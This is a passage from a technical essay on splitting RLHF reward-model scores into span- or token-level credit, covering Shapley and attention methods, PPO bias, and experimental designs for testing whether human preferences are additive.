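When spans depend on each other, the error is reversed, and a span can receive too little credit. After the first step of the router instructions, the second step brings the total to 1 but receives only ½. An unrelated tip worth 0.7 on its own would receive the full 0.7, so the update favours the tip even though the total would then be 0.7 instead of 1.

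For two spans, the error has a simple form. What the second span really adds is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})$, and its Shapley credit is

$$\phi_2=\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]-\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

The last bracket is the interaction, so Shapley credit is off by half of it and is exact when the spans are additive. These methods can divide a score without an additive preference, but Shapley credit needs additivity for its usual updates to be unbiased.

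Cao and colleagues state a theorem that the best policy is the same with Shapley rewards as with a single reward at the end, and *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) restates it. The proof shows that the credits add up to the original score when later rewards are not discounted. It is also meant to express the change in rewards as a difference of potentials, but it never gives a potential that depends only on the text so far. Such a potential would also make it safe to count only later rewards, but none can exist in the gas example, because the first mention's credit depends on what comes next. The theorem therefore applies to an algorithm that actually maximizes the expected total, but Cao and colleagues trained with PPO.

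The experiments on film reviews and dialogue assigned only 80% of the score as Shapley credit and the rest at the end of the response. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In the example where repetition lowers the score, the second mention would still receive 0.48 and stopping would receive 0.2. The results suggest that the bias did little harm in those tasks, though no experiment measured it.

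*ShapE-GRPO* (2026) criticizes many token-level methods for dividing the score by a heuristic instead of a uniquely justified rule. The Shapley value is such a rule because it is the only division in which the credits add up to the score, equal contributions earn equal credit, a span that never changes the score earns nothing, and the credits for a sum of two scores are the sums of the separate credits. These are conditions for dividing a finished response's score fairly, but a fair division can still give a model the wrong incentive for its next sentence.

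Attention shares also depend on later text. Chan and colleagues supply a potential, but it contains the finished response's score and attention weights, so it works only if the beginning of a response determines the rest. This is true when a model always picks its most probable next token, but not in training, where the model samples its tokens.

Dividing the score can also bias the length of replies. Suppose the model has written one sentence, the finished reply will score 1 however it continues, and every sentence will get equal attention and therefore an equal share. After that first sentence, 0.5 of the score is still to come if the model writes one more, and 0.9 if it writes nine more. Updates that count only later rewards therefore favour the longer reply when the score is positive and the shorter one when it is negative.

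*S2T-RLHF* avoids this problem because it updates each token using the whole response's advantage, multiplied by that token's weight. But the weights can introduce their own bias. If two continuations lead to the same above-average score, training favors the one that receives more weight.

### The case for leaving the score whole

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, argue that there is no need to divide the score at all. Their trajectory policy gradient theorem assumes that the score is a sum of unknown token rewards, each of which depends only on the token and the text before it. The correct update for a token uses the rewards from that token onwards. Earlier rewards are already fixed when the model chooses the token, so including them doesn't change the update on average. Including them gives the whole score:

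$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, and $\nabla J$ is the direction in which to adjust the policy. The formula contains no token rewards, so a developer doesn't have to know them. Any score can be split into prefix-dependent rewards, so the assumption isn't restrictive, but it excludes Shapley and attention credits.

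Giving every token in a response the same credit can teach a model which tokens are better, but only over many responses. In the example with 20 sentences, individual totals vary widely, but responses that open with a good sentence score +1 on average and those that open with a bad one score −1.

The theorem concerns the average update, and an update can be right on average but very noisy. He and colleagues address this by subtracting a baseline from the score. Under a simplifying assumption, they find that a near-optimal update credits each token with the change it makes to the expected final score:

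$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{1:t}]-\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)\mid x,y_{1:t-1}].$$

These differences telescope, so an argument for leaving the score whole ends up supporting a split in which each span's reward depends on the text before it. RED has the same form but uses the reward model's output on partial text in place of the expected final score. He and colleagues propose estimating the expected scores by sampling several continuations from selected points in a response, but they have not tested this algorithm.

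They also suspect that token rewards help mainly by adding new information to the total, and less by assigning credit to the right tokens. The results for equal and attention shares count against this, because Chan and colleagues changed only how they divided the total. So does the earlier finding by Zhong and colleagues that removing the extra information from the total left token rewards just as helpful.

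### Bias and variance in PPO

The timing of rewards matters in PPO because the algorithm uses a critic, a network that predicts the reward still to come. A setting called $\lambda$ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. At $\lambda=1$, a token's update uses all the later rewards, which avoids bias but is noisy. At $\lambda=0$, it uses only the token's own reward and the critic's prediction of the rest, which is less noisy but biased if the prediction is wrong.

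The λ in generalized advantage estimation is usually set between 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so a score at the end affects the update to an early token almost entirely through the critic. Rewards given partway through the response are closer to that token, so they have more direct weight, and they leave less for the critic to predict. Chan and colleagues found that dividing the score in proportion to attention greatly reduced the critic's error in dialogue.

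With a perfect critic, RED would change nothing, because the critic would subtract exactly what the token rewards added. Its benefit must come from compensating for an imperfect critic, so the benefit could shrink as critics improve.

Li and colleagues tested how precise the credit has to be by adding random noise to every token's reward, with the same standard deviation as the rewards. They subtracted the total noise at the last token, so the response's total reward stayed the same. Training still did better than with a single reward at the end. But noise that averages zero doesn't push the model consistently in any direction, so this test doesn't cover credit that is consistently wrong, such as half a point for every redundant sentence.

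### Whether credit can be too fine

*S2T-RLHF* argues that assigning credit at a very fine grain makes training less stable. People judge claims, instructions and tone, which take at least a sentence to express. A reward model is a noisy estimate of those judgements, and dividing its score among tokens can turn its errors into strong rewards or penalties for particular words. The paper therefore divides the score among sentences first and limits how much token weights can differ.

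Its main evidence comes from training a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with three random seeds. The table shows how much PPO's objective changed between steps early in training and how far the model had moved from the reference model late in training.

| Division of the score | Step-to-step change, steps 0–1,000 | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0113 | 0.0052 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 | 0.0062 |
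| Tokens only | 0.0062 | 0.0090 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0084 |

Dividing the score among tokens alone was less stable than dividing it among sentences alone. But the undivided score had the largest step-to-step changes, so dividing the score more finely doesn't always make it less stable. The reported uncertainties are larger than the changes themselves.

In one run with a higher learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the average reward fell below zero with both attention and Shapley credit and stayed there for much of the run, while the sentence-based method remained stable. Cao and colleagues used a slightly higher rate for film reviews and dialogue, with different models, and their Shapley runs improved steadily, so fine-grained credit does not always lead to a collapse at such rates.

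The paper also attributes the instability of standard RLHF partly to most tokens in a response having advantages with the same sign. Its own weights keep that sign the same for every token, so any gain in stability must come from changing the size of the updates. The exact shares don't seem to matter much, since the win rate against standard RLHF fell only from 53.3% to 51.4% when equal shares replaced bargaining between sentences.

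Computing the credit slows training. On the same hardware, a training step took 11.7 seconds with standard RLHF, 13.2 with attention shares, 21.2 with bargaining and 27.0 with Shapley credit. The comparisons trained every method for the same number of steps, but standard RLHF could take nearly twice as many steps as bargaining in the same time. Cao and colleagues did compare methods by GPU time in their summarization task. Shapley credit for phrases produced more reward per GPU hour than the alternatives, while Shapley credit for single tokens produced less than attention-based credit.

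## How could the conditions be tested on AI responses?

The most direct test is a crossed experiment, in which people compare replies that combine every version of each span with every version of the others. For the question about bleach and vinegar, a researcher could use these versions:

| Slot | Versions |
|---|---|
| Answer | "No, never mix them." · "Better not." · "That isn't safe." |
| Explanation | "Vinegar makes bleach give off chlorine gas." · "The fumes can damage your lungs." · "Bleach labels warn against it." |
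| Warning | "If your eyes or throat burn, get into fresh air." · left out |

All 18 combinations read as coherent replies. Judges see two at a time, in random order, and pick the better one.

A researcher can test preferential independence by changing a span that two replies share and checking whether judges still prefer the same reply. Suppose most judges prefer "No, never mix them." to "Better not." when both replies mention chlorine, but prefer "Better not." when both mention labels. Then no self-contained scores fit the majority's ranking. The test should also cover replies that share only one span. For example, if judges prefer the chlorine sentence without a warning to the sentence about labels with one, that preference should hold whichever of the three answers comes first.

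Testing double cancellation takes three answers, $a_1,a_2,a_3$, and three explanations, $b_1,b_2,b_3$, combined into replies with the same warning. Judges compare $(a_2,b_1)$ with $(a_1,b_2)$, $(a_3,b_2)$ with $(a_2,b_3)$, and $(a_3,b_1)$ with $(a_1,b_3)$. If they prefer the first reply in both of the first two pairs, the condition requires that they not prefer the second reply in the third pair.

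Additivity in log-odds is stricter because it requires "No, never mix them." to beat "Better not." at the same rate in every context. A change from 70% to 60% violates it, even though the winner stays the same.

### How many judgements it takes

A 70% win rate has log-odds of $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, and a 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.41. The interaction is the difference, 0.44. An estimate of log-odds from $n$ independent judgements has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$, where $p$ is the win rate. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

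For significance at the 5% level, the estimated interaction has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of experiments, the true interaction has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. Therefore

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{1}{0.7\times0.3}+\frac{1}{0.6\times0.4}\right)}{0.44^2}\approx 360$$

judgements per context, or 720 in total. A smaller interaction costs far more to detect. If the win rates are 70% and 65%, the experiment needs about 1,400 judgements per context.

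Lopsided comparisons also require many judgements. Win rates of 98% and 97% differ by 0.42 in log-odds, nearly as much as 70% and 60%, but detecting the difference takes about 3,900 judgements per context, so it is better to compare versions of similar quality.

Establishing a reversal can take fewer judgements. If an answer wins 60% of the time in one context and 40% in the other, about 270 judgements per context give an 81% chance of showing that both rates differ from 50%.

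These numbers apply to a single planned test. The 18 replies allow 18 comparisons that vary only the answer, and some may look significant by chance unless the researcher corrects for multiple comparisons. Results for one prompt are also weak evidence about others, so a serious study would repeat the design with many prompts.

### When judges have different tastes

Suppose some judges pick "No, never mix them." 90% of the time and the others pick it 50% of the time, whatever the explanation. If the first group makes up half of the sample in one context and a quarter in the other, the win rates are 70% and 60% even though there is no interaction. The researcher should therefore show both contexts to the same judges or assign judges to contexts at random.

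That precaution protects the single-slot comparisons but not the test of double cancellation. Here are three judges with additive preferences. The steps are the score increases from $a_1$ to $a_2$ and $a_2$ to $a_3$, and from $b_1$ to $b_2$ and $b_2$ to $b_3$.

| Judge | Answer steps | Explanation steps | $(a_2,b_1)$ or $(a_1,b_2)$ | $(a_3,b_2)$ or $(a_2,b_3)$ | $(a_3,b_1)$ or $(a_1,b_3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
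| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 4 | $(a_2,b_1)$ | $(a_2,b_3)$ | $(a_1,b_3)$ |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 4, 1 | $(a_1,b_2)$ | $(a_3,b_2)$ | $(a_1,b_3)$ |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | $(a_2,b_1)$ | $(a_3,b_2)$ | $(a_3,b_1)$ |
| Majority | | | $(a_2,b_1)$ | $(a_3,b_2)$ | $(a_1,b_3)$ |

The majority violates double cancellation even though no individual judge does. So a researcher has to run this test on each judge separately, which requires many judgements from each.

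### The closest experiments so far

No published study seems to have varied the spans of AI responses in all combinations and collected people's preferences between the results. The closest experiment with people is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). It gave 308 people factual questions, each with an AI answer that was right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three linked sources. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with the AI's.

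| Added to the answer | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The questions were ones that most people get wrong. People agreed more often with the wrong answers when no sources were given, but more often with the right answers when there were sources. For answers without an explanation, the estimated interaction between sources and correctness was 0.83 in log-odds, nearly twice that in the example above. However, the study measured agreement rather than preference, and sources can change people's minds through the linked pages as well as the reply's text. Of the 308 people, 119 clicked on at least one link.

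The same people rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. For correct answers, the average was 2.58 with nothing added, 5.52 with an explanation, 4.45 with sources and 5.99 with both. Explanations and sources therefore seem to partly substitute for each other. However, adding the two separate effects to 2.58 would give 7.39, which is above the scale's maximum, so some of this interaction must come from the scale's upper limit.

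*Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a paper on base-rate neglect, shows that a bounded scale can also create the opposite pattern. Suppose a judge's underlying score is −2, each of two sentences adds 1, and an S-shaped curve converts the score to a rating from 0 to 100. The ratings are 12 with neither sentence, 27 with either one and 50 with both. The second sentence adds 15 points on its own and 23 after the first, although its effect on the underlying score is the same in both cases. Analysing pairwise choices in log-odds avoids this problem if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

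Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran a crossed study of choices with a language model as the judge. They asked GPT-4o to recommend one of two products. The description of one product had three slots, each holding either a sales claim (popularity, a recommendation or scarcity) or a neutral sentence. They tested all eight combinations on six pairs of products. The interactions between two claims were 0.19, −0.08 and 0.50 in log-odds, and the three-way interaction was −0.08. None was statistically significant, but all four confidence intervals included 0.44. The results are consistent with additive effects, but also with interactions large enough to matter.

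They also found that a sentence's value can carry over poorly from one product to another. They measured each claim's value as the price increase at which GPT-4o chose the product only half the time. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth 19.8% of the price for headphones and 1.9% for a coffee machine.

Measuring value in money also revealed a difference that choice rates couldn't show because they were already near 100%. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose a product with a strong popularity claim every time and one with a neutral sentence 99% of the time. But the claim was worth 12.9% of the price, and the neutral sentence only 2.0%.

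### A cheaper test on a reward model

A reward model can score thousands of responses with little compute, and it normally gives the same text the same score. Six spans with two versions each make 64 possible responses. Their scores determine an overall average, six main effects, 15 pairwise interactions and 42 interactions among three or more spans.

Each main effect is the difference between two averages of 32 scores. For a pair of spans, write $r_{11}$, $r_{10}$, $r_{01}$ and $r_{00}$ for the scores of the four combinations of their versions. The interaction is

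$$r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00},$$

averaged over the 16 ways of filling the other four slots.

Changing one span at a time can't reveal this, because it provides only the scores $r_{11}$, $r_{10}$ and $r_{01}$. This limitation applies to the earlier replies about resetting a router, where both steps are needed, and about toxic gas, where either mention is enough.

| Reply | Complete | Without the first sentence | Without the second | Without both, if effects add up | Without both, actual |
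|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router steps | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gas mentions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The single deletions suggest that each router step is worth a full point and that neither mention of the gas is worth anything. Only deleting both sentences shows that this is wrong. *S2T-RLHF* has this limitation because it perturbs one sentence at a time.

Nikulkov gives a small example of an incomplete crossing. A reward model scored several answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy, including "Rome", "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" and "Rome, also known as The City of Love". The bare "Rome" scored highest. To find out whether the effect of a nickname depends on the city, one would also have to score "Paris" with each nickname and without one.

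Scoring only half of the combinations can also be misleading. In *A Cautionary Note on Designing Discrete Choice Experiments*, Carson, Louviere and Wasi simulated choices with main effects of −1, 0.5 and 0.5 and some interactions. They estimated main effects of −0.77, 0.15 and 0.14 from half of the eight combinations, and −1.04, 0.51 and 0.51 from all eight with the same number of choices.

Spans may interact differently in a reward model's scores than in people's preferences. The reward-model test is therefore most useful for finding pairs of spans that seem to interact strongly, which a researcher can then test with 720 human judgements per pair.

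### What happens when researchers perturb text

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, masked many parts of a text at once and recorded how a model's output changed. In one task, a classifier judged film reviews of 256 to 512 words. In two others, a Llama model answered questions about passages. They predicted the outputs for new masks, both from each part's separate effect alone and with interactions between parts included. Including interactions improved the fit by about 15 to 25% on average.

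They also found that interactions among several parts usually came with interactions among smaller subsets of those parts. If reward models behave similarly, testing pairs would uncover most of the larger interactions. Larger interactions can still be worth testing directly. In a 128-sentence text in *SPEX* (2025), the most important three-way interaction joined the three sentences that people had labelled as relevant.

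Some research on token rewards already produces data suitable for these tests. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes scoring every masked version of a response with a reward model to calculate Shapley values. The same scores could be used to calculate every interaction between tokens, but the Shapley formula averages the scores into one number per token.

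Deletion studies are harder to interpret. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem in four sets of mathematics problems. The selected solutions were correct 66.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for a single solution. When the reward model saw only the second half of each solution, its selections were correct 65.5% of the time. Accuracy may have dropped because the first half was informative in itself or because the second half was harder to judge without it, and deleting one half can't distinguish these explanations.

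The splicing results are clearer evidence of dependence on context. Removing the problem changed the reward model's scores less than replacing it with a different problem or changing its numbers. The scores apparently depended on whether the problem and solution matched. Self-contained span scores allow this interaction between prompt and response, but a similar splice between two halves of a response would test them.

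Any such study needs an estimate of how much scores change for irrelevant reasons. In *reWordBench* (2025), adding quotation marks, spaces around punctuation or a Twitter handle changed the accuracy of nine out of ten reward models by at most about two percentage points. Adding a Twitter handle raised the tenth model's accuracy from 71% to 80%.

When a model judges several texts together, their order affects its scores. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had a model score 16 summaries at once and measured how the scores changed when it was told to weigh certain qualities more or less. These changes correlated at 0.68 between repeats with the same order, but at only 0.32 between different orders. Averaging over eight orders raised the correlation to 0.78.

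### Measuring what a sum would cost

The share of variance that a sum explains says little about what goes wrong in training. Two other measures are more useful.

One measure is the reversal rate. Each span's two versions are compared in all 32 settings of the other five spans, and the rate is the share of comparisons won by the version that usually loses. A rate of 0% means the order never changes, and 50% is the maximum. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a related measure for single edits. It changes the formatting or tone of a preferred response without changing its content, and records whether the reward model now prefers the rejected one. Reversals caused by differences no larger than those such edits produce should count for little.

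The other is the loss from selection. If we choose the response whose main effects have the highest total, the loss is the best available score minus that response's actual score. Dividing the loss by the gap between the best and average scores gives a percentage.

The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a user asks for a birthday message, and the opening and the ending can each be in rhyme or in prose.

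| | Rhyming ending | Prose ending |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyming opening | 5 | 0 |
| Prose opening | 3 | 4 |

On average, prose openings and rhyming endings score higher, so a sum of span rewards selects a prose opening with a rhyming ending. That message scores 3, the average of the four, so the loss is 100%.

In the earlier table of contradictory replies about bleach, the preferred explanation changes when the answer changes, so the reversal rate for explanations is 50%. A sum of span-level rewards still selects the best reply, so the loss is zero.

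Even then, the sum can be a worse training signal. If the reference model writes all four bleach replies equally often and the drift penalty has a weight of 1, a policy trained on the actual scores averages 4.65, while one trained on the sum averages 4.25. The second policy drifts less, but it is still 0.17 worse after the penalty.

Butler and colleagues measured a similar loss in their own tasks. They used each fitted model to choose the parts of a text whose removal should change the output most. Removing the parts chosen with interactions changed the output over 20% more than removing those chosen from separate effects alone.

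People can check a selection loss directly by comparing the reply selected by a sum of span-level rewards with the reply selected by a model with interactions. If they prefer the second reply 60% of the time, about 200 judgements should be enough to show it. These judgements have to be new, because the data used for selection tend to overstate the quality of the selected reply.

### Combinations that make no sense

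The crossed experiment excludes the sentence "Yes, that works well" because it contradicts the chlorine sentence. This makes the replies easier to judge, but it also removes contradictions, one of the most likely causes of reversals. A design that allows only coherent replies is therefore biased towards finding additivity.

People react to contradictions in AI responses. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with the AI 69.7% of the time after contradictory explanations and 83.3% after consistent ones.

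The more likely a model is to write such a combination, the more that combination should count, but training on span rewards changes these probabilities. In the birthday example, it would push the model towards the mixed message. It is therefore safer to include incoherent combinations and report their results separately. Masked text needs particular caution, because how a reward model scores text with missing words may have little to do with how it scores complete sentences.

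The format of the experiment can affect judges too. Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016), in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments*, found signs that which combinations people are shown influences how they answer. A judge who sees the same sentences recombined twenty times may start to look only at what differs, which would make their choices more additive than an ordinary reader's.

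### Where one span ends and the next begins

The choice of span boundaries can create or remove an interaction. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) measured how adding words to the phrase "this movie is" changed a classifier's estimate of how positive it was. "Not" and "bad" each lowered the estimate, but "not bad" had a strong positive effect beyond that of the separate words. The effects of "horribly" and "bad" were largely redundant. Both pairs contain interactions between spans if each word is its own span, but if each pair is treated as one span, its score includes the interaction.

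Merging spans always helps an additive model fit the scores. In the crossed experiment, the model has five free numbers: two each for the answer and the explanation, and one for the warning. If the answer and explanation are merged into a single span with nine versions, the model has nine free numbers, and the test can no longer detect any interaction between the two. Treating the whole reply as one span takes 17 free numbers and fits any scores, but nothing carries over to other replies.

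*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* treats how a text is divided into spans as a setting to tune. This is reasonable for training, but a test of additivity should fix the span boundaries in advance or report results for several divisions. It should also hold out some combinations of span versions and predict their scores from the rest. When spans are larger, each version occurs in fewer responses, so there is less evidence about whether its score carries over to other responses.
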